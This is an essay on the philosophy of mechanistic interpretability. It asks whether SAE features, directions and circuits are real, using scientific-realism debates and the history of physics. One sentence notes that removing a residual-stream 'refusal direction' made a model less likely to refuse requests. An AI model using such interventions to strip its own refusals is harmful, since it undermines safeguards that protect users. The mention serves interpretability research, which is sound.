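# Are the features, concepts and circuits of interpretability research real, or useful abstractions?

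## What interpretability researchers posit, and why it cannot simply be read off

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's millions or billions of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what any one of them will do. Researchers work backwards from these numbers, explaining the network's behaviour by positing features (internal units that stand for something, such as a dog's ear or a French word), concepts (whatever those units stand for) and circuits (mechanisms that compute one thing from another). The file that stores a network lists none of these. Researchers infer them, much as chemists once inferred atoms, and disagree about whether they are discovering parts of the network or inventing good ways to talk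 about it.

### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a table of learned numbers (the weights), applies a nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. An activation is the list of numbers at one point in this chain for one input. A list of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, which is why researchers talk about directions in "activation space". A neuron is a single entry in the list, at a place where the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately.

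Some neurons seem to have a single clear meaning, but not all do. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. As the image is rotated, one neuron's response gradually fades and the neuron for the next orientation begins to respond. They also set the weights by hand to implement their account of curve detection, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. But the same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and their visualisations gave no sign of any common element. Neurons like this are called "polysemantic". Attention heads, another standard component, have the same problem, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*,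 conclude that networks do not divide naturally into the parts from which engineers build them.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, to which every layer adds something. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then an MLP step, an ordinary block of neurons, works on one token at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After layer L its value is

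h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where h_0 is the vector the token starts with, and a_k and m_k are what the attention and MLP steps of layer k add. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

No nonlinear function acts on these entries one by one, so there is little reason to expect any single entry to mean anything. Rotating the whole space by an arbitrary amount, and multiplying the matching rotation into every weight matrix that takes from the stream or adds to it, changes every coordinate but should leave the network computing the same function. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 entries in its stream, after removing one normalisation step's small dependence on the axes. The rotations hardly changed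 the model's test loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, which was about 3.02. Retraining from a different random starting point changes the loss more.

The axes are not entirely arbitrary, though. Some coordinates take values far larger than the rest, which should not happen if the network had spread its information over random directions. The three researchers suspect that the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, causes these large values because it treats each weight separately. When they trained models with random rotations built in, the large values disappeared from the stream and the models performed just as well, so the values seem to be a side effect of training rather than something the network needs.

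Rotating the axes changes a direction's coordinates but not the direction itself. So the experiment counts against treating coordinates, but not directions, as the units of explanation.

### Features as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is (at least roughly) a weighted sum of feature directions:

h ≈ x_1·W_1 + x_2·W_2 + x_3·W_3 + …

Each W_i is a fixed direction belonging to one feature, and each x_i is the strength of that feature for the current input. In word embeddings (the vectors that language software assigns to words), for example, king − man + woman comes out near queen, as if one direction stood for gender. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. A feature can depend on the input in a highly nonlinear way, as whether a picture contains a dog depends on its pixels.

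The weak version of the hypothesis is that some concepts have their own directions, and the strong version is that all of them do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, finds decent support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one. It treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a plausible reason why the hypothesis should hold at all. Because most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature in one step if the feature has its own direction. The paper also concedes that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". Researchers therefore cannot establish linearity before they know what the features are.

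In d dimensions, only d directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, where one active feature makes several others appear weakly active. If each feature is rare, two are seldom active together, so the interference does little harm, and a nonlinear function such as ReLU can filter much of it out.

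Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network. They generated artificial data with five features of unequal importance and trained the network to compress the five values into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were all active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

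Because the researchers had made the five features themselves, they could say that superposition was the "ground truth" about this network rather than an interpretation imposed afterwards. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model. Olah and colleagues found suggestive evidence of superposition in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car-detecting neuron and the next spreads the car information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. But as Barez and colleagues point out, polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own, so finding them does not prove that superposition is the cause.

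### Autoencoders, probes and interventions

If features are directions and there are more of them than dimensions, someone has to work out which directions they are. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a second, smaller network that takes an activation h, computes a long list of coefficients z, and rebuilds h as

z_1·D_1 + z_2·D_2 + z_3·D_3 + …

The D_i are directions in a learned dictionary, which has many more entries than h has dimensions. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ times the sum of the coefficients, where the researcher chooses λ. The second term pushes most coefficients to zero, so each activation is reconstructed as a weighted sum of a few directions. Researchers or automated pipelines then propose a label for each direction based on the inputs that produce its largest coefficients.

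SAEs have found many directions with sensible-looking labels, but they lose some of the information in the activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test that replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with a dictionary of 16 million entries. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Two SAEs trained on the same network can also learn different dictionaries.

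To train a probe, the researcher first picks a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. They then collect activations for sentences with and without it, and train a small classifier to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about the property, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. The tense might be recoverable only as a by-product, as a person's age might be from their handwriting.

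Researchers test whether an internal value matters by changing it and observing the effect on later computation and on the output. These interventions include removing a component ("ablation"), replacing its value with one recorded on another input ("patching"), and adding some multiple of a direction ("steering"). In one well-known experiment, adding a particular direction to the residual stream made a language model more likely to refuse requests, and removing it made the model less likely to refuse. Interventions give stronger evidence than probes because they test what the network does with a direction, not only what an outsider can extract.

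### Vehicles and contents

Researchers do not agree on exactly what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in their toy-model paper. The first, any function of the input, would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, properties that humans understand, would exclude chemical structures that a protein-folding model may well detect but no chemist has noticed. They settled loosely on the third, properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that it is slightly circular. More recently, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and nodes in circuits among the things called features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

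A more basic confusion is that "feature" sometimes means something inside the network and sometimes something in the input. Olah and colleagues write that "neural networks consist of meaningful, understandable features", and that early layers contain features such as curve detectors, which are parts of the network. Later in the same essay, they describe "neurons dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of the dog in the input image.

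The philosopher Iwan Williams noticed the slide and proposed a remedy from the philosophy of mind in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). He separates the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal item that does the representing, from its content, which is the thing represented. On a paper map, the vehicle is a blue line and the content is a river. In InceptionV1, the vehicle might be a neuron or a direction, and the content a curve or a dog's head.

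Interpretability researchers ask separate questions about contents and vehicles. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of each: whether a language model represents causal facts about the world or only patterns among words (contents), and whether it uses single neurons or oblique directions to do so (vehicles). Researchers could answer the second question completely and still not know what any of the vehicles represent. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a vehicle represent cats rather than, say, cat-shaped things.

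It is clearest to use "feature" for the vehicle and "concept" for the content. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. Their example is "financial institution", which stays the same across many sentences even though the word "bank" does not. They add that a concept need not have a human name. A network might constantly reuse a unit of information that no language has a word for.

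Circuits are easier to define. Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, consisting of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. In one InceptionV1 circuit, a car neuron takes input from features for windows and wheels, with weights arranged so that it responds when the windows are at the top and the wheels at the bottom. In another, the network handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then merges them into a detector for heads facing either way. Researchers studying language models often use coarser nodes, such as whole attention heads, and look for the smallest set that reproduces some ability. Others trace how features interact on one prompt. Proposed circuits are testable, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. But a circuit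 whose nodes are features can be no better defined than those features.

### Everything visible, nothing divided

Anyone with a copy of a network can run it on a sentence as often as they like and print every activation and weight exactly, but they cannot tell from the printout how to divide those numbers into features. This differs from the problem nineteenth-century chemists had with atoms, which were too small to see with their instruments.

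Take an activation with just two entries, (2.6, 0.8). One researcher has a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and writes:

(2.6, 0.8) = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8)

A colleague has a dictionary with (1, 0) and (0, 1), and writes:

(2.6, 0.8) = 2.6·(1, 0) + 0.8·(0, 1)

Both sums give exactly the same activation, so measuring it more precisely won't show which set of features is right. They also disagree about the direction they share. Suppose both have labelled (1, 0) "French", and she has labelled (0.6, 0.8) "food". He thinks the input is French to degree 2.6. She thinks it is French to degree 2, and that the other 0.6 is interference from the food direction, which partly overlaps with the French direction.

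Superposition makes the problem worse, because even two people who share a dictionary containing all three directions can disagree about how to decompose (2.6, 0.8). It also equals 2.3 times (1, 0) plus 0.4 times (0, 1) plus 0.5 times (0.6, 0.8), and infinitely many other combinations give the same vector.

More data might help. Suppose that across thousands of inputs, most activations lie along (1, 0) or along (0.6, 0.8). Her dictionary then describes a typical activation with one coefficient where his often needs two, and an SAE limited to two directions would favour hers because of its sparsity penalty. That may be a reason to prefer her dictionary, but the preference for few coefficients came from the person who designed the SAE, and it can't be the only criterion. The direction (0.956, 0.294) reproduces the original activation with a single coefficient of about 2.72, so by that standard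 it is better than either dictionary. Taken to the limit, this approach gives every data point its own direction, which is as sparse as possible but explains nothing. Sharkey and colleagues mention this limit as a danger of ever larger and sparser dictionaries.

Interventions can provide evidence for one dictionary over the other. If each researcher deletes the second feature in their own dictionary, she subtracts (0.6, 0.8) and is left with (2, 0), while he subtracts (0, 0.8) and is left with (2.6, 0). The rest of the network may well respond differently to these two vectors. If her edit stops the model talking about food and leaves its French intact, while his garbles both, most people would count that as evidence for her dictionary. This would not quite refute his, since he can describe her edit in his own terms, as a cut of 0.6 to one feature and 0.8 to the other. But he has no explanation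 of why that particular pair of cuts should work so well.

### Four questions about one direction

People who ask whether a feature is real may be asking any of four questions, and answering yes to one does not imply yes to the others.

1. Does the item exist in the network? In one sense this is trivial, because every direction exists in activation space, including all the ones nobody has thought of. The question has content only if it asks whether something about the activations or the computation singles this direction out.

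2. Does it mean what its label says? *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its title from an SAE direction with a "coffee" label that also responds to coffins. That direction may be a perfectly good part of the network with a bad name. Olah and colleagues worried about a subtler version, the difference between an object detector and a detector for a texture that usually comes with the object.

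3. Does the network use it? A probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the output. Only interventions speak to this directly, and Barez and colleagues build the requirement into their definition, on which a feature must be causally relevant to its concept as well as predictive of it. That is a reasonable definition, though it means that calling something a feature already claims a good deal.

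4. Is it the only correct unit? The refusal direction does well on the other questions, since adding it and removing it have the effects its label would lead one to expect. Barez and colleagues still warn that it may be one of several structures that carry refusal, spread over different layers and components. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that there has to be one true decomposition at all. Biologists study cells, organs and whole ecosystems without asking which of them is the real one, and a network may likewise have several good divisions, each suited to a different purpose.

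## What "real" can mean: realism, instrumentalism and the positions between

Two researchers can accept every experiment on a direction and still disagree about whether the feature is real, because they disagree about how much of a successful theory we are justified in believing. Philosophers of science have argued about this for more than a century, mostly about atoms and electrons, and several have concluded that we are justified in believing only part of such a theory.

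Many people would say that Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, has a Golden Gate Bridge feature. This well-known claim separates the positions quite well. The evidence comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers trained an SAE on the model's activations and found a direction with large coefficients on pictures of the bridge and on text about it in several languages. When they fixed the coefficient at ten times its usual maximum, the model began describing itself as the bridge.

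### Five attitudes to a successful theory

Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, defines scientific realism as the view that "science seeks the truth and sometimes finds it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* adds what most definitions have in common, which is that this includes knowledge of things nobody can observe. Stathis Psillos, in a 1999 book also called *Scientific Realism*, splits the view into three claims:

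1. The world has a definite structure that does not depend on what anyone thinks about it.
2. Statements about unobservable things mean what they appear to mean, and are true or false.
3. Mature theories that predict successfully are approximately true, and the things they posit exist.

Strict instrumentalists reject the second claim. They treat "electron" as a device for inferring one set of measurements from another. *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (Hempel, 1958) describes an extreme version in which theoretical terms are "meaningless auxiliary marks", so a theory, like a slide rule, is neither true nor false. Milder instrumentalists allow that a theory might be true, but think its truth adds nothing to its value.

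Bas van Fraassen accepts the second claim but does not accept the third. According to his constructive empiricism, set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980), science aims for theories that are "empirically adequate", meaning that everything they imply about observable things is correct. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and working with its concepts. Whether electrons exist is a legitimate question, but a scientist doesn't need to answer it. Bastianelli, in *Putnam’s no Miracles Argument*, quotes van Fraassen's summary of scientific activity as "one of construction rather than discovery". Accepting a theory is still a substantial commitment, because empirical adequacy covers observable events that nobody has checked or ever will.

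Ian Hacking and John Worrall each accept part of the third claim. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Hacking describes physicists who, while searching for quarks, changed the charge on a niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. He comments, "if you can spray them then they are real". His position, called entity realism, is that people who use electrons as tools for investigating something else have good reason to believe electrons exist, even if every current theory about them is wrong.

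In a 1989 paper, Worrall instead defended structural realism, the view that we should believe in the relations a theory's equations describe but stay agnostic about the nature of the things related. He argued that equations have often survived after physicists gave up the physical picture that accompanied them.

| | What "this model has a Golden Gate Bridge feature" asserts | What remains in doubt, or unasked |
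|---|---|---|
| Realist | The network contains a unit that stands for the bridge, and contained it before anyone trained an SAE | Details, such as the exact direction or the best label |
| Instrumentalist | Treating the direction as a bridge detector helps people predict and steer the model | Whether anything in the network answers to the phrase: not worth asking |
| Constructive empiricist | The description fits everything observable about the model, including inputs nobody has tried | Whether the rest of the claim is true: a fair question, but no need to answer it |
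| Entity realist | Something is there, because people can turn it up and use it to produce effects | The theory around it, such as linear representation or superposition |
| Structural realist | The network has a stable pattern of relations among bridge inputs, neighbouring features and outputs | What the feature is, over and above its place in the pattern |

Entity realism is harder to apply to interpretability than researchers' frequent manipulation of features may suggest. Spraying a ball with electrons requires electrons to exist, but researchers can add any vector to a network's activations, and even a random one will usually change the output if it is large enough. Being able to amplify a direction therefore shows very little. The evidence has to come from effects that are specific to the bridge and that random directions of the same size do not produce.

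Structural realism has nearly the opposite problem. It handles the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream well, since rotating the space preserves the angles between directions. But structure alone is too easy to find, as the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, because one can define relations with whatever structure one wants on any collection with enough members. A structural realist must therefore specify which relations count, and in a network the causal ones are the natural choice.

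### The no-miracles argument

Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Our best theories make accurate predictions, including about phenomena that nobody had in mind when devising them.
2. If these theories were far from the truth, their success would be a miracle.
3. We should prefer an explanation of their success that needs no miracle.
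4. So our best theories are approximately true, and the things they posit exist.

Van Fraassen's reply, which Bastianelli quotes, is that theories compete in "a jungle red in tooth and claw". Scientists discard the ones that fail, so the success of the survivors is unsurprising. Realists answer that this explains why textbook theories are successful, but not why any particular theory keeps succeeding. Similarly, a talent show's selection process explains why all the finalists can sing, but not what enables any one of them to do it. Van Fraassen can say that the theory describes a regularity among observable things, and that nothing deeper need be true. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that counts as an explanation.

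The philosopher Colin Howson objected instead that the argument ignores base rates, which I think matters more for interpretability. Suppose that one candidate theory in 1,000 is true, that true theories always pass their tests, and that false ones pass 5% of the time. Out of 100,000 candidates, 100 true theories and 4,995 false ones will pass. Any given false theory is unlikely to succeed, as the second premise requires, but a successful theory has only about a 2% chance of being true. This is a concern for anyone who automatically labels millions of SAE directions and keeps the labels that pass a test.

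Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann rescued the argument by using the success rate of a whole field. If half of all the theories in a field pass, and false ones pass only 5% of the time, then at least 47% of the theories must be true, and one that passes has about a 95% chance of being true. But researchers can use this version only if they keep count of their failures.

### The pessimistic induction

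Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) is the usual source for the main argument from history:

1. Many past theories were successful in their day.
2. By present standards most of them were false, and central terms such as "phlogiston" and "caloric" referred to nothing.
3. Present theories have the same kind of support that those theories had.
4. So present theories are probably false too, and their central terms may well refer to nothing.

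Lyons, in *Scientific Realism*, thinks it is wrong to read the 1981 paper as an inductive argument, although Laudan endorsed the inductive version elsewhere. On his reading, the discarded theories are counterexamples to the realist's hypothesis that successful theories are approximately true, so they do not have to be a fair sample, and with enough of them nobody can justifiably believe the hypothesis.

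The main reply, which Psillos developed in detail, is to believe only in the parts of a theory that produced its successes. In old theories, these were often the parts that later scientists kept, and the discarded parts had contributed little. It is hard to identify the successful parts without hindsight. Interpretability researchers can do this more easily than historians, since they can delete one feature from an explanation and check whether the explanation's predictions get worse. But they also have some reason for pessimism, because their field is young and many of them have already moved from neurons to directions as the basic unit.

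### Underdetermination

The third argument does not depend on history at all:

1. Every theory has a rival that posits different things but agrees with it about everything observable.
2. Evidence supports a theory only by confirming its observable consequences, so the two rivals always have equal support.
3. Nobody should believe one of two equally supported rivals over the other.
4. So nobody should believe what a theory adds to the observations.

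Norton, in *Realism*, criticizes the second premise as a naive account of confirmation, in which a theory gains support merely by implying things that turn out true. The theory that the world came into existence last Tuesday, complete with fossils and everyone's memories, implies the same observations as ordinary geology, but hardly anyone thinks that fossils support both theories equally well.

The first premise is also open to doubt, because the rivals that philosophers offer in physics are often contrived. This defence is weaker for neural networks, where serious rivals are easy to find. The two dictionaries for the activation (2.6, 0.8) were serious rivals, and even a deletion experiment that favoured one would not quite have refuted the other.

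### Observable and unobservable inside a network

Van Fraassen counts something as observable if a human being could perceive it without instruments. Jupiter's moons qualify because an astronaut could go and look at them, but a particle in a cloud chamber does not, because people see only its trail.

It seems more sensible to treat activations as observable data than as unobservable entities, although the choice is not obvious. An activation is the result of a calculation that anyone with the weights and the prompt could in principle do by hand, given enough time. A strict reader might object that an activation is a pattern of electric charge in a memory chip, that nobody has ever seen one, and that the number on the screen is an instrument reading. On that view, only prompts and outputs are observable.

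In that case the coefficient of the Golden Gate direction is data too, because it is calculated from the activation by a formula. A constructive empiricist can believe that the direction exists, that its coefficient is high on text about the bridge, and that raising the coefficient changed what the model wrote. Perhaps they can still be agnostic about whether the network is really organised into units like this one, or whether the direction represents the bridge or only correlates with it. But these are questions about competing descriptions of something we can observe, and van Fraassen's distinction gives little guidance on them because it was designed for hidden things.

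Treating activations as data also makes empirical adequacy much harder to achieve, because a theory of a network's features would have to fit every activation on every possible input. SAEs lose some of the information in the activations, so as complete theories they fail van Fraassen's test as well as the realist's. The claim about the bridge might still be empirically adequate on its own, if it is not meant to describe the rest of the network.

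*What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, by Richmond, suggests a way to set aside the question of whether a direction "really" represents anything. Someone who found a computer on a beach and tried to work out how it operates would describe some parts as AND-gates and the electrical impulses as 1s and 0s, because this lets them use logic to model the machine's causal structure. The model can be right or wrong about that structure whether or not the impulses represent numbers in any strict philosophical sense. Richmond defends this as a realist account. On this account, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" for a direction in Claude would be part of a hypothesis about what makes the direction active and what effects it then has. Researchers could test that hypothesis without a theory of meaning.

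### Shorthand and surplus meaning

Psychologists had a version of this problem in the 1940s with words like "drive", "habit strength" and "libido". MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) argued in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables* that their colleagues were using such words in two different ways.

An intervening variable is shorthand for a relation among measurements. Electrical resistance is their example from physics: to say that a wire has a certain resistance is to say that so many volts will produce so many amperes. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, also asserts that something exists or happens which nobody has observed. MacCorquodale and Meehl borrow the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's phrase "surplus meaning" for this extra content. They give three tests for a pure intervening variable:

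- Every word in the statement about it is reducible to measurements.
- The truth of the empirical laws is enough to make the statement true. (Hypothetical constructs fail here. The kinetic theory of gases implies that pressure times volume is constant at a fixed temperature, but that law does not imply that gases consist of particles.)
- Its quantity comes straight out of the empirical equations, by grouping terms.

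The psychologist Clark Hull's formula for habit strength, a measure of how well an animal has learned a response, passes all three:

H = M · (1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the amount of reward, t its delay, t′ the mismatch in timing between stimulus and response, and N the number of rewarded trials. The other letters are constants. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that the four factors can be grouped in different ways to define 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables. No experiment on behaviour could favour one set over another, so the choice is purely a matter of convenience.

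An SAE coefficient is an intervening variable in this sense. The SAE computes it from the activation by a fixed formula, so the only question about its existence is whether the arithmetic was done correctly. When a realist says the model has a Golden Gate Bridge feature, that feature is a hypothetical construct, and the claim could be false even if every coefficient is correct.

MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted hypothetical constructs but objected to people introducing them without noticing. Psychoanalysts might introduce "libido" as a name for a set of sexual needs, then a few pages later describe it as a thing with causal powers that flows, gets dammed up and returns to earlier channels. Nobody could take that seriously as an account of the nervous system, which has no channels for such a fluid. The term "deception feature" could easily change in the same way, from a name for a coefficient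 that is high on stories about lying to a name for the thing inside the model that makes it lie.

Their remedy was to state the extra claims openly and check them against evidence from the level below. Psychologists in 1948 had to rely on neurophysiology, which was in its infancy, whereas interpretability researchers have the complete weights and activations and so have less excuse for leaving such claims unchecked.

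### The theoretician's dilemma

Hempel asked why scientists should bother with surplus meaning. Suppose a theory leads from an observation, through claims about unobservable things, to a prediction. The rule "if you observe this, expect that" would give the same prediction without those claims. So theoretical terms are unnecessary whether or not they serve their purpose. Hempel called this the theoretician's dilemma.

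In easy cases the detour through theoretical terms is optional. The specific gravity of an object is its weight divided by its volume, and a solid floats if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. Anyone who dislikes the term can talk about weight divided by volume instead. Most theoretical terms have no such definition, but the logician William Craig proved that for nearly any theory there is a second one that uses only the observational vocabulary and has exactly the same observational consequences. The second theory has an infinite list of axioms, which in effect states those consequences one by one.

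Hempel answered by denying that the only purpose of a theory is to connect observations by deduction. White phosphorus smells of garlic, burns the skin, and dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether. In Hempel's simplified theory, it also ignites at 30°C. The theory allows other substances to have the first five properties, so nobody can deduce from those properties that a sample will ignite at 30°C. Yet a chemist who found all five would sensibly conclude that the sample was phosphorus and keep it below that temperature. Craig's replacement for this theory contains only logical truths, so it would not help the chemist. Hempel added that theories with theoretical terms are simpler and suggest more new research.

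Lutz records in *On Hempel on Hempel* that Hempel later called the general picture of theories behind his earlier paper "misleading in several respects", though not strictly untenable. The phosphorus example still seems sound to me, since it needs only a rough distinction between what the chemist has checked and what the chemist infers.

The dilemma is sharper for neural networks, because the theory without theoretical terms is finite and already stored on a disk. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the full trace of a computation the "straightforward explanation". It amounts to a proof that the network gives this output for this input, it is always correct, and it doesn't mention features. So nobody needs features to predict what a network will do on an input they can run.

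Hempel's answer still works, though. A trace covers only one input, but someone who has seen the bridge direction respond to English text, Japanese text and photographs can guess how it will respond to Greek text, and to classes of input far too large to run. That is a good reason to keep talking about features, but an instrumentalist can fully accept it.

### The Explanatory View Hypothesis

Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis, probably the most explicit statement of realism in the field, holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. The goal is to find what they call the ur-explanation, an idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it learned. They describe features as "unseen entities that we must posit and discover", like subatomic particles.

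They include realism in the definition of mechanistic interpretability by requiring that a valid explanation refer to real entities. "The ether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" goes step by step from cause to effect, but it fails this requirement because the ether doesn't exist. An explanation that treated the bridge feature as a useful fiction would also fail it.

Their argument uses the no-miracles argument twice, first on the network and then on the researcher's explanation of it:

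1. Well-trained networks predict new data extraordinarily well.
2. This would be a miracle unless their representations and computations corresponded, at least roughly, to things and laws in the world.
3. So networks contain real representations, and there is an ur-explanation to find.
4. Suppose a researcher's explanation successfully predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations work as representations.
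5. This too would be a miracle unless the explanation roughly matched the ur-explanation.
6. So the researcher's explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

They add that the ur-explanation is unique.

A weak version of the first half is plausible, since a network that predicts well on new data has presumably picked up something about the world. But it might have done so with a large collection of rules of thumb, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks rely on faulty heuristics or memorised answers. It also doesn't follow that people could understand what the network has learned. They propose a separate conjecture for that, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and say they offer no argument for its truth.

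Uniqueness is the weakest premise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they argue for it in an appendix, but there they only list it among the conclusions. The no-miracles argument could not have established it anyway, since a theory's success is a reason to think that the theory is right about something, but not that every alternative is wrong about it.

The fifth step depends on uniqueness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the activations it gives at each layer closely match the network's own. Both dictionaries for (2.6, 0.8) are perfectly faithful in this sense, but they identify different features as present. If only one of them matches the ur-explanation, the other still predicts the activation exactly, and its success doesn't require a miracle.

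They could try to secure uniqueness by choosing a level of detail, but this also leads to trouble. They endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and accept that the right precision depends on what the interpreter wants to do. At the finest scale, the only complete account of what the network computes is the trace, which contains no features. At coarser scales, features appear, but rival sets of them fit about equally well. To call one set *the* explanation, a realist needs a reason to prefer it that doesn't depend on the interpreter's purposes. One candidate is how much the set compresses the data, which is roughly Daniel Dennett's criterion for a real pattern.

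## Gravity, potential energy and other unobservables of physics

A realist about features has to show that part of the description reflects the network itself and not the choices of the person describing it. Physicists have long had to make this kind of distinction about their own unobservables. Almost all of them accept that atoms exist, but hardly any would say that a ball on a shelf has one true amount of potential energy.

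### Gravity without a mechanism

According to Newton's law, two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G·m_1·m_2 / r²

where m_1 and m_2 are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law accounted for the motions of planets, moons, comets and tides, but Newton could not explain how the Sun pulls on the Earth across empty space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaac Newton* records that Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Leibniz regarded this as an occult power, because Newton had proposed no mechanism that worked by contact.

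The rival theory did have a mechanism, a vortex of fine matter that carried the planets round the Sun. But Newton pointed out in the *General Scholium*, an essay added to his *Principia* in 1713, that the vortex could not fit the facts. To match one of Kepler's laws, the time each part of the vortex took to circle the Sun would have to grow as the square of its distance from the Sun, but to match another, it would have to grow as the 3/2 power of that distance. Comets also cross the planets' paths in every direction, which they could hardly do in a vortex.

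Newton admitted in the same essay that he had not discovered the cause of gravity, and added "I frame no hypotheses". A few lines later he wrote that "gravity does really exist" and acts according to his laws, which counts against reading him as an instrumentalist, as people sometimes do. Kirsten Walsh reads him as objecting only to causes that nobody could infer from experiment. He believed in gravity and its law but suspended judgement about their cause. An interpretability researcher could likewise believe in a direction that reliably makes a model refuse requests, without having a theory of why networks would represent things as directions.

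In 1915 Einstein replaced the force with curved spacetime. Mass and energy curve spacetime, and a falling body follows the straightest path available. Where gravity is weak, Einstein's equation reduces to

∇²φ = 4πGρ

which is Newton's law in another form. Here ρ is the density of matter, φ is the gravitational potential, and ∇² measures how φ at a point compares with its average nearby. In the words of *From Geometry to Gravity* (2026), Newtonian gravitation describes a spacetime "so slightly curved that it is almost flat", which is why the old law is still good enough for steering spacecraft. The new theory even depends on the old one for a number. *Lecture Notes on General Relativity* sets the constant in Einstein's equation by requiring the right answer in the Newtonian limit.

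A structural realist would expect this outcome, since the equation survived even though the force was dropped. But even Newton's own theory does not need the force. In the 1920s Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs rewrote it using curved spacetime instead, and falling bodies follow exactly the same paths in both versions. An astronomer in 1800 who had observed every falling body in the universe therefore could not have told whether a force or curvature was responsible. Weatherall (2014), in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, argues that the two versions are equivalent in a strong sense if one treats the gravitational potential as partly conventional, and are otherwise different theories.

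### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its calculated orbit. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris assumed that Newton's law of gravity was correct and that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where the planet had to be. John Couch Adams made a similar calculation in England. In September 1846, Johann Galle searched that part of the sky from Berlin and found Neptune on his first night of looking, within one degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

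Mercury's orbit also differed from what Newtonian gravity predicted. The point where it comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 574 arcseconds a century, and the pull of the other planets explains only about 531. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that one or more unseen bodies inside Mercury's orbit caused the rest. Astronomers called the supposed planet Vulcan, and several people reported seeing it, including two during the solar eclipse of 1878, but nobody could confirm the sightings. *The expanding universe* (2017) notes that when Einstein developed general relativity, Newtonian gravity accurately explained all but one of the many relevant observations. The exception was Mercury's orbit, and Einstein's theory accounted for the remaining 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

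Before astronomers looked for them, the cases for Neptune and Vulcan were much alike. For each, Le Verrier had chosen a mass and an orbit that would remove a discrepancy, and with that much freedom his success is not very surprising. Astronomers then saw Neptune, which was a different kind of evidence because the planet's light had played no part in the calculation.

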